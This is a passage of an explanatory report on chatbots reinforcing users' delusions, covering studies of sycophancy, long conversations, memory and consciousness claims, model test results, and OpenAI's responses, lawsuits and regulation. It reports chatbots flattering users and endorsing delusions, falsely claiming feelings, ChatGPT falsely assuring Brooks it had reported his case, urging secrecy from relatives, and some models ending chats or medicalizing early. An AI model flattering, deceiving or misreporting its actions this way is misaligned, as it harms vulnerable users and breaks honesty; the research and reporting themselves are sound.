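| 2 | 2.25 to 1 | 69% |
| 4 | 5.1 to 1 | 84% |
| 8 | 26 to 1 | 96% |
| 12 | 130 to 1 | 99.2% |

No single reply is very persuasive, but as the user grows more confident in the false claim, she gets more replies that support it. At 84 per cent confidence she asserts the claim in 84 per cent of rounds, and a fully sycophantic chatbot supports it just as often. Chandra and colleagues ran 10,000 conversations of 100 rounds for each level of sycophancy. Users almost never became 99 per cent sure of the false claim with an impartial chatbot, but half did with a fully sycophantic one. Even when only a tenth of the replies were sycophantic, significantly more users became that sure than with the impartial chatbot.

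Restricting the chatbot to true statements helped but didn't solve the problem, because it could still choose which facts to present. When the claim is false, a randomly chosen fact supports it 40 per cent of the time, but at least one of the two facts the chatbot can choose from supports it 64 per cent of the time. A chatbot can therefore mislead people even if it cites a real source for everything it writes.

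Warning the user also helped. A user who knew that the chatbot might be sycophantic could estimate how sycophantic it was and discount its replies. But when 10 to 50 per cent of the replies were sycophantic, she still went wrong more often than with an impartial chatbot. Above that range, the flattery was so obvious that she stopped trusting the chatbot. Moderate flattery may therefore be harder to guard against than the extreme kind people joked about in April 2025.

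The unwarned user is somewhat less ideal than the title implies, because she starts with a false belief about the chatbot. She treats her own opinion as new evidence when the chatbot repeats it. Lewis seems to have made the same mistake when he wrote that GPT had "independently" recognized his pattern. The warned user is a better test of the title's claim, and she was harder to mislead.

The model also explains false confidence better than it explains psychosis. Enough contrary evidence would change its users' minds, however sure they became, whereas a delusion persists despite such evidence. The model fits Brooks, who eventually realized he was wrong, better than it fits Ms. A, who needed hospital treatment. It also leaves out friends, newspapers and everything else that might correct a person between chats.

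### Very long conversations

A language model writes each reply to fit the whole conversation so far, including any errors in its own earlier answers. *Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?* (2026) examined 150 ordinary conversations and found that models relied too heavily on their own past replies in roughly 14 per cent of turns. In one example, a user moved a story to a new location and the model confused the new location with the old one.

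Mehta and colleagues tried to measure how delusional messages influence later ones in the 19 users' logs. Their model predicts the chance that the next message will endorse a delusion from the speaker's baseline and two influences, one from the other party and one from the speaker's own earlier messages:

log-odds of a delusional message = baseline + β₁z₁ + β₂z₂

Each z is a running total that goes up with every delusional message and fades with every turn:

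new z = e^(−λ) × (old z + number of new delusional messages)

A large β means a strong influence, and a large λ means the influence fades quickly. The table shows what the average estimates imply for a single delusional message.

| Influence | Odds of a delusional message in the next turn | Turns until the influence halves |
| --- | --- | --- |
| User on chatbot | × 3.5 | 0.5 |
| Chatbot on user | × 1.7 | 0.8 |
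| User on own later messages | × 2.1 | 2.4 |
| Chatbot on own later messages | × 2.6 | 2.5 |

A user can easily push the chatbot into a delusional reply, but the effect soon fades. The chatbot's influence on itself lasts longer and builds up. If it has endorsed the delusion in every message for some time, the chance that it will do so again rises from about 7 to about 81 per cent, even if the user's recent messages contain nothing delusional. Averaged over the logs, the chatbot's influence on itself was by far the largest of the four influences. Mehta and colleagues compare the chatbot to a flywheel, which keeps turning after a push.

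The researchers also tested a version of the model in which the chatbot had no influence on the user. It fitted the logs significantly worse, which they take as support for a two-way loop. That support is limited, because with nearly 400,000 messages even a small influence would be statistically significant. The user and chatbot may also have been reacting to the topic, which can stay delusional for hours, rather than to each other. The software that labeled each message also processed the three before it, so a user's "yes, exactly" could be labeled delusional because of what the chatbot had just written. Mehta and colleagues note that only an experiment could settle the question, and that trying to make people delusional would be unethical.

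Their estimate of the chatbot's influence on itself is easier to test because the test needs no user. *DelusionEval* put extra messages from the same conversation before some passages and asked GPT-5.4, an OpenAI model from March 2026, to continue. For every 100 extra messages, the rate of delusional behavior rose by about 4 percentage points, and the rate of discouraging harm fell by about 4. The researchers controlled for how much of the same behavior the earlier replies contained, so the model wasn't just copying bad examples.

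Starting a new conversation removes all of this text. It is probably the simplest thing a worried user or relative can do, provided that the chatbot doesn't carry over information from the old one.

### Memory across chats

*Technological folie à deux* describes how chatbots with memory store information about a user and add some of it to the text the language model receives in each new chat. For most people, this means ChatGPT remembers details such as a vegetarian diet. For someone like Lewis, the stored information might include a statement that he has uncovered a hidden system, so each new chat would start with the delusion already in place.

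In April 2025, OpenAI extended ChatGPT's memory so that it could draw on a paying user's past conversations as well as a list of saved facts. The update that made ChatGPT more flattering came out the same month, and the first press reports followed shortly after. The timing can't show which change mattered more, or whether either did.

Nobody appears to have measured how much memory contributes. *DelusionEval* replayed passages from old conversations to GPT-4o without memory, and the model's rate of delusional behavior was 50.3 per cent, compared with 86.2 per cent in the original logs. Memory may explain some of the difference, but much of it is probably because the researchers picked passages in which the chatbot had behaved badly, so a second attempt would tend to look better even under the same conditions.

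A determined user can also create continuity between chats without the memory feature. One person in the chat-log study asked the chatbot for a ritual message that would preserve its personality, then pasted the message into one conversation after another. Switching memory off would have done little for this person, but it might do more for people who don't realize that the chatbot can draw on earlier chats.

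### Claims of feeling or consciousness

The chatbots in the 19 logs implied in 21.2 per cent of their messages that they had feelings or consciousness, and they did so at least once with all but one user. Moore and colleagues treat every such claim as false. All 19 users wrote as if the chatbot were conscious.

A model learns to make these claims from human writing, in which nearly everyone who says "I" has feelings. Its training text also includes a lot of science fiction about machines that wake up, so a user who asks whether it is secretly alive is giving it a prompt that resembles the start of a familiar story. *DelusionEval* gives an example from Qwen3.5, a Chinese model whose written reasoning outsiders can read. The reasoning included a note that the model shouldn't claim to be sentient "in a scientific sense", but concluded that within the story it was alive through the user's love.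 The model's reasoning treated the conversation as fiction, but the user might not have. One person in the chat-log study began by writing fiction with a chatbot and came to believe it was a sentient version of one of the characters.

These claims may also keep people talking. After the user or the chatbot expressed romantic interest, the conversation continued for more than twice as long, on average, as it did after other messages. Chatbots were also 3.9 times more likely to claim or imply consciousness in the three messages after a user expressed romantic interest. Researchers can't tell from the logs whether the affection prolonged the conversations or whether people who were already absorbed were both more affectionate and more talkative.

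A paper in *JMIR Mental Health* reviews the risks of emotional relationships with chatbots, including companion apps such as Replika. According to Dupré (2026), in *The AI Chatbots That Tech Companies Are Aggressively Pushing to Billions*, the paper links these relationships to "addiction-like attachment", worsening symptoms, harmful advice and self-harm, and also mentions possible benefits such as a short-term drop in loneliness. The article's headline says that chatbots "appear to be causing" serious harm. The paper draws on existing research and reports a link, which is a weaker claim because lonely and unwell people may be more likely to seek such relationships.

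### Constant availability

ChatGPT is available at any hour and never gets bored or changes the subject, while a friend who hears about a secret pattern at two in the morning will eventually want to go to bed. *Tool or Companion?* lists constant availability among things people can't easily find elsewhere. This availability is also much of what makes a chatbot useful, so it is the hardest of the five features to call a defect.

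Some of the logs record heavy use. The largest contains 121,415 messages over 583 days, or about 208 a day counting both sides, and the longest single conversation in the study had 5,067 messages. *Conversational Artificial Intelligence and Neuropsychiatric Risk* summarizes a review of 36 cases from the media, in which people typically used a chatbot every day, often for several hours. The time before problems appeared ranged from less than 48 hours to months. But reporters look for dramatic cases, and heavy use can be a symptom of illness as well as a cause.

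A chatbot's availability most plausibly does harm through lost sleep, though the Danish man with the diary seems to have slept fairly normally. Availability also exposes users to every other feature for longer. A user can get twelve flattering replies from a chatbot in twenty minutes, while getting as many from a busy friend would take months.

None of these studies compares people whose access was limited with people who could talk as long as they liked. A company could do this by sending randomly chosen heavy users a reminder to stop at midnight and checking whether they slept more than the others.

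### Tests with invented users

Since researchers can't ethically expose ill people to a harmful chatbot, they have mostly tested chatbots with simulated users. *The Psychogenic Machine* (2025), an early example, used 16 scripted conversations of 12 turns each, on delusional themes such as being a messiah. Many of the models it tested confirmed the delusions. Nicholls, Hutto and colleagues (2026), in *“AI Psychosis” in Context*, used a much longer conversation with a simulated user who believed that the world was a computer simulation. They tested models at the first message, after 50 turns and after all 116. GPT-4o, Grok and Gemini were the riskiest, according to 404 Media, and GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5 did better.

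In *How LLMs Respond to Escalating Delusions*, Sterna, Dudzic and colleagues (2026) examined when models detect that something is wrong. In late 2025, they sent 15 models the same 30 messages, one a day, written in the voice of a fictional man who was stressed, isolated and short of sleep, and who slowly became psychotic. Four trained psychology students rated the replies.

| Model | First day it treated the problem as a possible illness | Days on which it advised him to step back from the chatbot |
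| --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 3 | 28 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 5 | 23 |
| GPT-5.1 Instant | 7 | 0 |
| GPT-4o | 22 | 1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Never | 0 |

GPT-5.1 Instant noticed the man's illness fairly early but kept offering to help him and never suggested that he take a break. Sterna and colleagues also criticize Claude Haiku 4.5, the fastest model to notice, for medicalizing the problem too early. A man with mild odd experiences who is told on the third day to see a professional may switch to a friendlier chatbot. Claude Opus 4.1 ended the conversation instead of answering the last message, an ability Anthropic had given it for the model's welfare rather than the user's.

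The script was fixed, so a sensible reply on day 5 had no effect on what the man wrote on day 6. This makes the models easy to compare, but the test can't show whether any of them would have helped him. Each model also went through the script only once.

Even a carefully designed chatbot test can be misleading if it doesn't use the version the public uses. Researchers usually reach models through an API, a connection meant for software developers, instead of the app. In *LLM Spirals of Delusion*, Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues (2026) compared the two for ChatGPT in 56 conversations of 20 turns, with another model playing the user. GPT-4o showed nearly twice as much bad behavior, such as flattery and reinforcing delusions, through the API as in the app. The app version also referred users to outside help 40 times as often. With GPT-5 the difference was smaller and in the opposite direction.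 When Kirgis and colleagues tested the same API connection again two months later, its behavior had completely reversed.

In the app, GPT-4o showed three times as much bad behavior per turn as GPT-5. This comparison uses the versions that people talked to, and it fits Ms. A's experience of the two models. It doesn't show that GPT-5 made fewer people ill, because the tests measure the chatbot's behavior and not its effect on real people. The users were simulated, and how easily they came to believe something depended on the researchers' instructions.

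### How newer models do

*DelusionEval* has the most useful figures on models from 2026 because the users' messages are real. The table's figures for each behavior come from passages the researchers selected for that behavior, so they are much higher than the rates in everyday use.

| | Endorsed the delusion | Implied feelings or consciousness | Discouraged self-harm |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Original chatbots | 85.4% | 81.1% | 28.0% |
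| GPT-4o | 36.7% | 45.4% | 30.0% |
| Grok 4.20 | 62.3% | 66.2% | 37.4% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 32.1% | 50.2% | 37.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 12.3% | 27.3% | 47.4% |
| GPT-5.4 | 1.2% | 13.9% | 70.0% |

Given the same conversations, Grok 4.20 endorsed the delusion about fifty times as often as GPT-5.4, which makes it unlikely that all language models inherently agree with deluded users. Luke Nicholls, who led the study with the 116-turn conversation, calls this behavior "a preventable alignment failure, not an inherent property of the technology", as quoted by PC Gamer. The figures are stronger evidence that it is a preventable alignment failure than anything available in July 2025.

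Newer or larger models didn't always do better. Gemini 2.5 Pro endorsed delusions more often than the smaller Flash-Lite, and letting GPT-5.4 reason at length before answering made no statistically clear difference. A model that rarely endorsed delusions could still handle self-harm badly. Qwen3.5-9B, a small model, endorsed the delusion in only 9 per cent of its replies but discouraged self-harm in just 5.7 per cent.

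Some caution about GPT-5.4's lead is reasonable. GPT-5.1, also from OpenAI, scored the replies and may give higher scores to answers written in a familiar style. The researchers used the API, which Kirgis and colleagues found can differ from the app. The passages about self-harm came from only six people. By December 2026 the companies had released newer models, which *DelusionEval* didn't test. Published tests tend to lag behind the products. *SimAI* (2026), a November paper on tests with 42 simulated users, still used GPT-4o, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5.

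Even GPT-5.4 still did worse in long conversations. In passages where a user expressed suicidal thoughts, it failed to discourage self-harm in 30 per cent of its replies. With 350 earlier messages added, the rate rose to 41.1 per cent. Most of the test uses passages of no more than 20 messages, because longer ones are expensive to run and hard to anonymize, so conversations as long as Brooks's remain largely untested.

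## Who should prevent the harm and what has been done

Grok 4.20 and GPT-5.4 scored very differently on the same conversations, so a company clearly has a good deal of control over how its chatbot answers a deluded user. People still disagree about what else the company should do for that user, such as watching for signs of illness, interrupting the chat or alerting a relative.

In its first response to questions about Lewis, OpenAI committed to none of these. It referred Wilkins to an old statement that it was "seeing more signs that people are forming connections or bonds with ChatGPT" and had to approach such interactions with care, which didn't mention delusions. The company already employed the psychiatrist it had mentioned to Futurism. Gizmodo's *OpenAI Is Having a Mental Health Crisis* dates the hiring to March 2025, four months before Lewis's posts.

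### What OpenAI knew in March 2025

Strange emails also began to reach the company's leaders that month, according to *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), which drew on interviews with more than 40 current and former employees. The senders told Sam Altman and others that ChatGPT understood them as no person ever had and was explaining the mysteries of the universe. Altman asked a few lieutenants to look into it. Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, said the emails "got it on our radar". But OpenAI's investigations team was looking for fraud, foreign influence operations and child exploitation. Nobody was searching conversations for signs of distress, so the company couldn't tell how many such users it had.

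OpenAI also published a study that month by its safety researchers and a team at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). They surveyed more than 4,000 ChatGPT users and followed 981 people who used it daily for a month. The heaviest users had the worst mental and social outcomes on average.

The safety researchers suggested encouraging people in very long sessions to take a break, but they weren't sure how hard to press the product team. Three employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that some people at the company thought the study was too small and poorly designed. The company didn't act on the idea until August.

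The doubters had a point, at least about psychosis, because even at NIMH's highest estimate of the base rate, only 0.08 new cases would be expected among 981 people in a month. People who already felt bad may also have used ChatGPT more. But OpenAI didn't need strong evidence to try a reminder that anyone could dismiss with one click, and it could have tried one in March. According to the employees, the researchers hesitated and nobody else took up the idea. No executive seems to have rejected it.

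### The update that users liked

Wilson Hobbs and other critics suspected that commercial incentives shaped such decisions, though in July 2025 they had little inside evidence. Employees have since described how OpenAI chose the flattering GPT-4o update that it withdrew that April. Engineers made many candidate versions and tested the best few on some users. Those users preferred the answers of one version, which staff called HH, and were more likely to come back to it daily. The team responsible for ChatGPT's tone then tried HH and said it felt off because its answers were too geared toward prolonging the conversation and praised users extravagantly, but OpenAI released it anyway.

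When users complained, OpenAI went back to GG, its late March version. Altman described the last couple of updates as too "sycophant-y", and GG was one of them, but going back to an earlier version would have meant losing improvements in math, science and coding. So GG was the default version in May, when Eugene Torres and Allan Brooks had their conversations.

OpenAI overrode a warning from its own staff to release a version of ChatGPT that did well on the rate at which users returned, an important measure for the product team. This is the best evidence so far on motive, but it does not show that the company wanted ChatGPT to flatter people. OpenAI traced the flattery to training that gave too much weight to exchanges users had liked, which fits its public explanation.

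OpenAI defends tracking whether users return in *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for*, a post of 4 August 2025. It wrote that it doesn't aim to hold people's attention and that less time in the product is often a sign of success, but that it tracks returns because they show ChatGPT is useful. That is a reasonable way to interpret visits from someone who wants help with another spreadsheet, but the figures don't distinguish that person from a man who comes back every day and believes ChatGPT is revealing his secret mission.

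### What OpenAI changed

In the same post, published eighteen days after Lewis's screenshots, OpenAI wrote that there had been rare instances where GPT-4o "fell short in recognizing signs of delusion or emotional dependency". It also started showing break reminders during long sessions. No public evidence connects either step to Lewis. The post came three weeks before the parents of Adam Raine, a California teenager, filed a wrongful death suit, although Gizmodo writes that the suit finally got the company to act publicly.

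In *OpenAI Finally Admits ChatGPT Causes Psychiatric Harm* (Psychiatric Times, 2025), a psychiatrist welcomed the change but expected it to last only as long as bad press and lawsuits kept the company scared. The headline overstates OpenAI's admission, which was that its model had missed signs of delusion, not that it had caused delusions.

OpenAI went further in *Helping people when they need it most*, published on 26 August 2025. It acknowledged that parts of a model's safety training can degrade as a conversation grows longer. It also gave an example that is recognizably mania, in which a user who hasn't slept for two nights says he is invincible and can drive around the clock. The company wrote that ChatGPT might treat this as play and "subtly reinforce it" by asking curious questions. OpenAI promised an update that would tell such a person to rest.

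The table lists the main changes and whether they deal with delusions.

| Date | Change | Does it deal with delusions? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| August 2025 | Break reminders in long sessions | Indirectly |
| August 2025 | GPT-5 replaces GPT-4o as the default model | Yes, it agrees with them less |
| September 2025 | Parental controls, with safety alerts | Not specifically |
| October 2025 | GPT-5 update for users in distress | Yes |
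| May 2026 | Safety notes that carry over between chats | No, only suicide, self-harm and violence |

OpenAI released the October update on the 3rd, according to its *Addendum to GPT‑5 System Card* (2025). More than 170 clinicians had worked on it. OpenAI scored the new version as following its guidelines in 92 per cent of over 1,000 difficult mental health conversations, compared with 27 per cent for the August version of GPT-5. This exaggerates the improvement, because OpenAI built the test around cases its existing models were getting wrong. Clinicians who compared the new version with GPT-4o found 39 per cent fewer undesirable replies, so about six in ten of those remained. The clinicians agreed with one another in only 71 to 77 per cent of cases, so part of the remainder may reflect disagreement about what makes a good reply.

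Outside experts also found GPT-5 safer. Nina Vasan, the Stanford psychiatrist, praised its advice but said it couldn't detect harmful patterns over a long conversation. An OpenAI spokesperson replied that the company had made "meaningful improvements" there.

Many users found the safer model cold, and some felt they had lost a friend. Altman told Platformer that OpenAI had "screwed some things up" by removing GPT-4o so abruptly. The company soon restored paying users' access to it and didn't retire it from ChatGPT until February 2026. In the meantime, OpenAI rerouted sensitive conversations to safer models, so users who chose GPT-4o sometimes got answers from another model.

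In October 2025 Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, declared a "Code Orange" over competition. He wrote that the safer version wasn't connecting with users, according to four employees who spoke to the *Times*. One goal in the memo was to increase daily users by 5 per cent before the end of the year. Altman said publicly that OpenAI had been able to "mitigate the serious mental health issues", and the company let users choose a friendlier personality. The tests with simulated distressed and deluded users showed that a chatbot can be friendly without agreeing with the user. But in April, employees had seen OpenAI give in to the same pressure to attract users.

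### Departures and the team that reads the chats

Several people who worked on these problems have left OpenAI. Andrea Vallone, a safety researcher who helped shape ChatGPT's answers to users in crisis, was due to leave at the end of 2025. Another researcher, Hitzig, resigned over the introduction of advertisements in ChatGPT and how OpenAI might use what Gizmodo quotes her as calling an "archive of human candor". Her departure is also relevant to the incentive argument, because advertisements, unlike flat subscriptions, can earn OpenAI more the longer people talk.

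In October 2026, three employees whom OpenAI had fired said the company had punished them for speaking up about safety. *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (Huo, 2026) reports that OpenAI says the three mishandled sensitive information. Their dispute is about safety in general, and people leave fast-growing companies for many reasons, so the departures are weak evidence of how OpenAI treats deluded users.

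Pulitzer Center's late 2026 report *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* describes a tiny group that has to search through millions of ChatGPT messages and can't keep up. One former reader, Sarah, felt as though she read people's diaries for a living.

OpenAI presents the small size of its review team as a privacy protection. In a statement on privacy, it wrote that automated systems would look for safety problems and that only critical risks, such as threats to someone's life, might reach "a small, highly vetted team of human reviewers". A larger team could reach more people in time but would also read more private conversations.

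The automated systems also miss cases. *ChatGPT's teen suicide safeguards failed to alert parents* (Chakarian, 2026) covered a report on this in October 2026. The failure involved safeguards against teen suicide, which OpenAI has had longest. A developing delusion is usually harder to spot than a stated wish to die, because the person may sound happy and full of plans.

### What Altman and Suleyman said

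Altman wrote on X on 10 August 2025, after the complaints about GPT-5, that OpenAI didn't want ChatGPT to reinforce the delusions of a user in a fragile mental state. He said he believed most people could tell reality from fiction or role-play, but a small percentage could not. He called user freedom a core principle and accepted some responsibility for the risks of new technology.

Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI division, was more worried about ordinary users. In an essay that month about AI that seems conscious, he doubted that the psychosis risk would be limited to people who already had mental health problems. He wanted companies to stop encouraging the idea that their chatbots are conscious and to design them not to seem conscious. His proposal would also have restricted Microsoft's own products, including its chatbot, Copilot.

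The two men disagree about how many people are at risk, and neither gave evidence. Both could be partly right, because the number of "vulnerable" people depends heavily on the definition. Mental health professionals told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that 5 to 15 per cent of the population may be prone to delusional thinking. Among the 800 million weekly users of late 2025, that would be 40 to 120 million people. Most of them will never become psychotic, but the group is too large for a company to treat as a rare exception when it designs a product.

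Altman was still answering questions about this in October 2026, when he said that OpenAI relied on experts who were unsure how best to handle people in crisis. Laura Reiley, a journalist whose daughter died by suicide after confiding in ChatGPT, rejected this answer. Giacomazzo's *Sam Altman Blasted by Grieving Mother Over ChatGPT's Role* reports that she wants OpenAI to give researchers access to the conversations of users who have died. The clinicians' ratings show that experts are indeed uncertain, but such access could reduce that uncertainty.

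### The lawsuits

Seven lawsuits filed in California state courts on 6 November 2025 accuse OpenAI of releasing GPT-4o too early, despite internal warnings that it was dangerously sycophantic and psychologically manipulative (Ortutay, 2025, *He was 17 and asked ChatGPT for help*). The suits were filed on behalf of six adults and one teenager, four of whom had died by suicide. The claims include wrongful death and negligence.

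Allan Brooks's suit is the one most clearly about delusions. Brooks alleges that ChatGPT was a "resource tool" for more than two years, then changed without warning, manipulated him and induced delusions, although he had no earlier mental illness. The timing gives this some support, because OpenAI released GG shortly before he asked about pi. But his two uneventful years don't prove that the change caused what followed, because he also asked a new kind of question, and many people who talked to GG had no such trouble.

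Another lawsuit describes how ChatGPT answered 1,460 messages from one manic user within 48 hours, according to an article that MIT Media Lab excerpts. That is an average of about one message every two minutes. Whatever started the mania, ChatGPT kept replying to someone who can hardly have slept.

OpenAI called the cases "incredibly heartbreaking" and at first said only that it was reviewing the filings. In *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026), it later said that people should reserve judgement because the cases involve many circumstances that the initial filings often leave out. This is a fair point about any lawsuit, since a complaint gives one side's account. A claim of "no prior mental illness" has the same weakness in a complaint as in a news story. OpenAI could use a plaintiff's drug use, lost sleep or family history to argue that the illness would have occurred anyway.

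That argument wouldn't necessarily clear the company. American courts generally hold that someone who negligently injures a person is liable for the harm even if that person was unusually frail. A vulnerable plaintiff could therefore win by proving that ChatGPT made an existing illness worse and that OpenAI failed to take reasonable care. Doctors also struggle to establish whether ChatGPT made a patient's illness worse. The *Times* account of HH is more relevant to whether OpenAI took reasonable care than to whether ChatGPT caused the harm.

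In February 2026, a California court combined several of the mental health cases into one proceeding, and the plaintiffs' lawyers said they planned to file more. No verdict has been reported since on whether ChatGPT brought on or worsened anyone's psychosis.

### Laws and regulators

American lawmakers have mostly dealt with suicide and children. California's law on companion chatbots, in force since January 2026, requires operators to have a procedure for users who express suicidal thoughts, but not for users with delusions. It also requires a notice that the chatbot is artificial if a reasonable person could be misled. The notice might help someone beginning to wonder, but would probably do little for someone already convinced.

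By late summer 2025, the US Federal Trade Commission had received seven complaints that chatbots had caused or amplified delusions and paranoia, according to *Chatbots Lead Users Into Rabbit Holes*. In one, a woman said her son had a "delusional breakdown" after ChatGPT told him to stop taking his medication and stop listening to his parents. Anyone can file such a complaint, and the commission doesn't have to verify it.

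In December 2025 dozens of state attorneys general wrote to OpenAI and other companies about chatbots' sycophantic and delusional answers, and asked for outside audits and a way to report incidents. The letter had no legal force, but the officials who signed it can sue. In 2026 several states subpoenaed OpenAI in an investigation of user safety, as Associated Press' *OpenAI hit with multistate probe into possible user harm* (2026) reported in June. OpenAI was then preparing to go public, so it had a strong reason to resolve questions about its liability.

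### The case for a duty to step in

OpenAI is often the only one able to notice a user's first psychotic episode. The user usually has no psychiatrist, can't recognize the delusion as one, and may be hiding it from relatives, as ChatGPT urged the Danish man with the diary to do. The company already searches chats for fraud and planned violence. Adler found that OpenAI's own safety tools repeatedly flagged ChatGPT's messages to Brooks, so part of the necessary technology existed. Brooks was also asking ChatGPT to report the problem, and it falsely assured him that it had.

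Critics who want such a duty often have in mind a system that detects illness and alerts someone. False positives, which already complicate OpenAI's weekly estimate, are a serious problem for that version. Suppose that 1 in 1,000 users is psychotic or manic in a given week, and that a detector is right 99 per cent of the time. It flags 99 per cent of those who are ill and clears 99 per cent of those who are not. The chance that a flagged user is ill is:

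(0.99 × 0.001) ÷ (0.99 × 0.001 + 0.01 × 0.999) = 0.09

The table gives the numbers for a million users. Its last row adds a second, equally accurate check for everyone the first check flags.

| | Ill | Well | Share who are well |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All users | 1,000 | 999,000 | 99.9% |
| Flagged once | 990 | 9,990 | 91% |
| Flagged twice | 980 | 100 | 9% |

One check flags ten healthy users for every ill one, because even 1 per cent of a very large group is a lot of people. The second check almost solves the problem, but only if the two make unrelated mistakes, and both would probably flag a novelist writing in the voice of a paranoid man. Checking again a week later would be better, since a delusion, unlike a novel, usually doesn't end. But OpenAI would then have to keep watching people who might be well, while those who were ill waited a week for help.

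The first check alone would flag about 13 million of the 1.2 billion weekly users. If a reviewer spent ten minutes on each, OpenAI would need around 55,000 full-time reviewers. Its actual system must be stricter, because it flagged only 0.07 per cent of users in total. At that rate the company would still need about 3,500 reviewers, which helps explain why a tiny team can't keep up.

### Matching the response to the certainty

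How much false alarms matter depends on how OpenAI responds to them. With ten mistaken flags for every correct one, a step is worth taking only if it helps an ill person more than ten times as much as it harms a healthy one. A break reminder easily meets that standard, since a healthy user can dismiss it in a second, and so does a more careful answer. A message to the user's mother may not, and a police visit almost certainly doesn't, because it can badly frighten a healthy person and frighten a paranoid one even more.

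Some of the simplest measures don't require judging the user's health. OpenAI can check ChatGPT's replies, as the tools that flagged the Brooks messages do, and stop it from telling users that they have made mathematical breakthroughs. Without reading any chats, it can also count messages and spot a user who has sent 1,460 in two days, although a programmer on a deadline might send nearly as many for ordinary work.

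These measures also make chatbots less useful for some users. Ms. A asked for "magical realism energy", a normal request from someone writing a story. A chatbot that refused to play along with ideas about secret brothers and hidden files would have been better for her, but it would also frustrate fans of SCP Foundation fiction. *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) describes how OpenAI tries to avoid this kind of overreaction. A model writes short notes about earlier warning signs, and ChatGPT uses them in later chats only when there is a serious safety concern. In OpenAI's tests, users showed no meaningful preference between ordinary answers written with and without the notes.

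The notes don't cover delusions, and OpenAI named biology and cybersecurity as areas it may explore next. A note that a user recently threatened violence is fairly easy to apply. A fair note about an odd belief is harder to write, and a mistaken note could make ChatGPT treat a healthy person as ill for weeks.

### Freedom and privacy

Some OpenAI employees argued about how much freedom users should have before ChatGPT existed. In 2020 the companion app Replika ran on OpenAI's language model, and many people fell in love with their chatbots. Gretchen Krueger, an OpenAI policy researcher, tested how the model answered questions about eating disorders and suicidal thoughts. She found some of its guidance disturbing and thought Replika's use of the model was risky. Others replied that adults should be allowed to do what they wanted. OpenAI and Replika eventually parted ways. Krueger left OpenAI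 in 2024 and now says that some of the harm to users "was not only foreseeable, it was foreseen".

The argument from freedom is convincing for a lonely man who knows what a chatbot is and enjoys talking to one. It is much weaker for someone who stays up all night because ChatGPT has told him the world depends on it, since his choice is based on a false claim. But OpenAI would have to decide which kind of user it is dealing with, and an adult who holds an unpopular religious or political belief has good reason not to want a company to make that decision.

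In July 2025, Altman said on a podcast quoted by Dazed that people should have the same kind of privacy with an AI as with a therapist. But therapists can generally break confidentiality in an emergency, and a good one would notice that a patient was becoming psychotic. If conversations with ChatGPT deserve the same privacy as therapy, it is fair to ask why ChatGPT shouldn't have some of a therapist's duties.

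In August 2025, OpenAI's rules were partly like a therapist's in that its reviewers could tell the police about an imminent threat of serious physical harm to others. The company did not refer cases of self-harm, out of respect for users' privacy. The headline of Slashdot's *OpenAI Is Scanning Users' ChatGPT Conversations and Reporting Content To Police* suggests that even this limited policy drew criticism for reading people's chats. That same month, critics also faulted OpenAI for missing disturbed users.

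The privacy objection would be stronger if nobody at OpenAI already saw users' conversations. *Inside 'Project Lily'* (Cox, 2026) reported from leaked documents that people read users' prompts to improve the company's models, and that some of the prompts contain sensitive personal information. A company that reads chats for this purpose can't easily argue that reading them to protect a user would go too far. But someone who reads a prompt for training has no reason to contact the user's family, and many users would mind that contact much more than having their prompts read.

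Letting people decide in advance avoids much of the conflict between protecting them and respecting their freedom. In February 2026 OpenAI said it would soon let adults name a trusted contact, whom it would notify if the user might need support. Sarma's patient with bipolar disorder, for example, could choose a sister while well. A false alarm would lead to little more than an awkward phone call. Michigan Public also describes a Discord group where people who have been through chatbot-linked breakdowns help one another. Its moderators stress that it doesn't replace therapy.

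People who have never been ill have little reason to name a contact, though, and many of those in the press reports and case studies were in their first episode. OpenAI could ask every new user for a contact during sign-up, as schools and employers do for emergencies. Many would skip the question, but those who answered would have a contact in place before anything went wrong.
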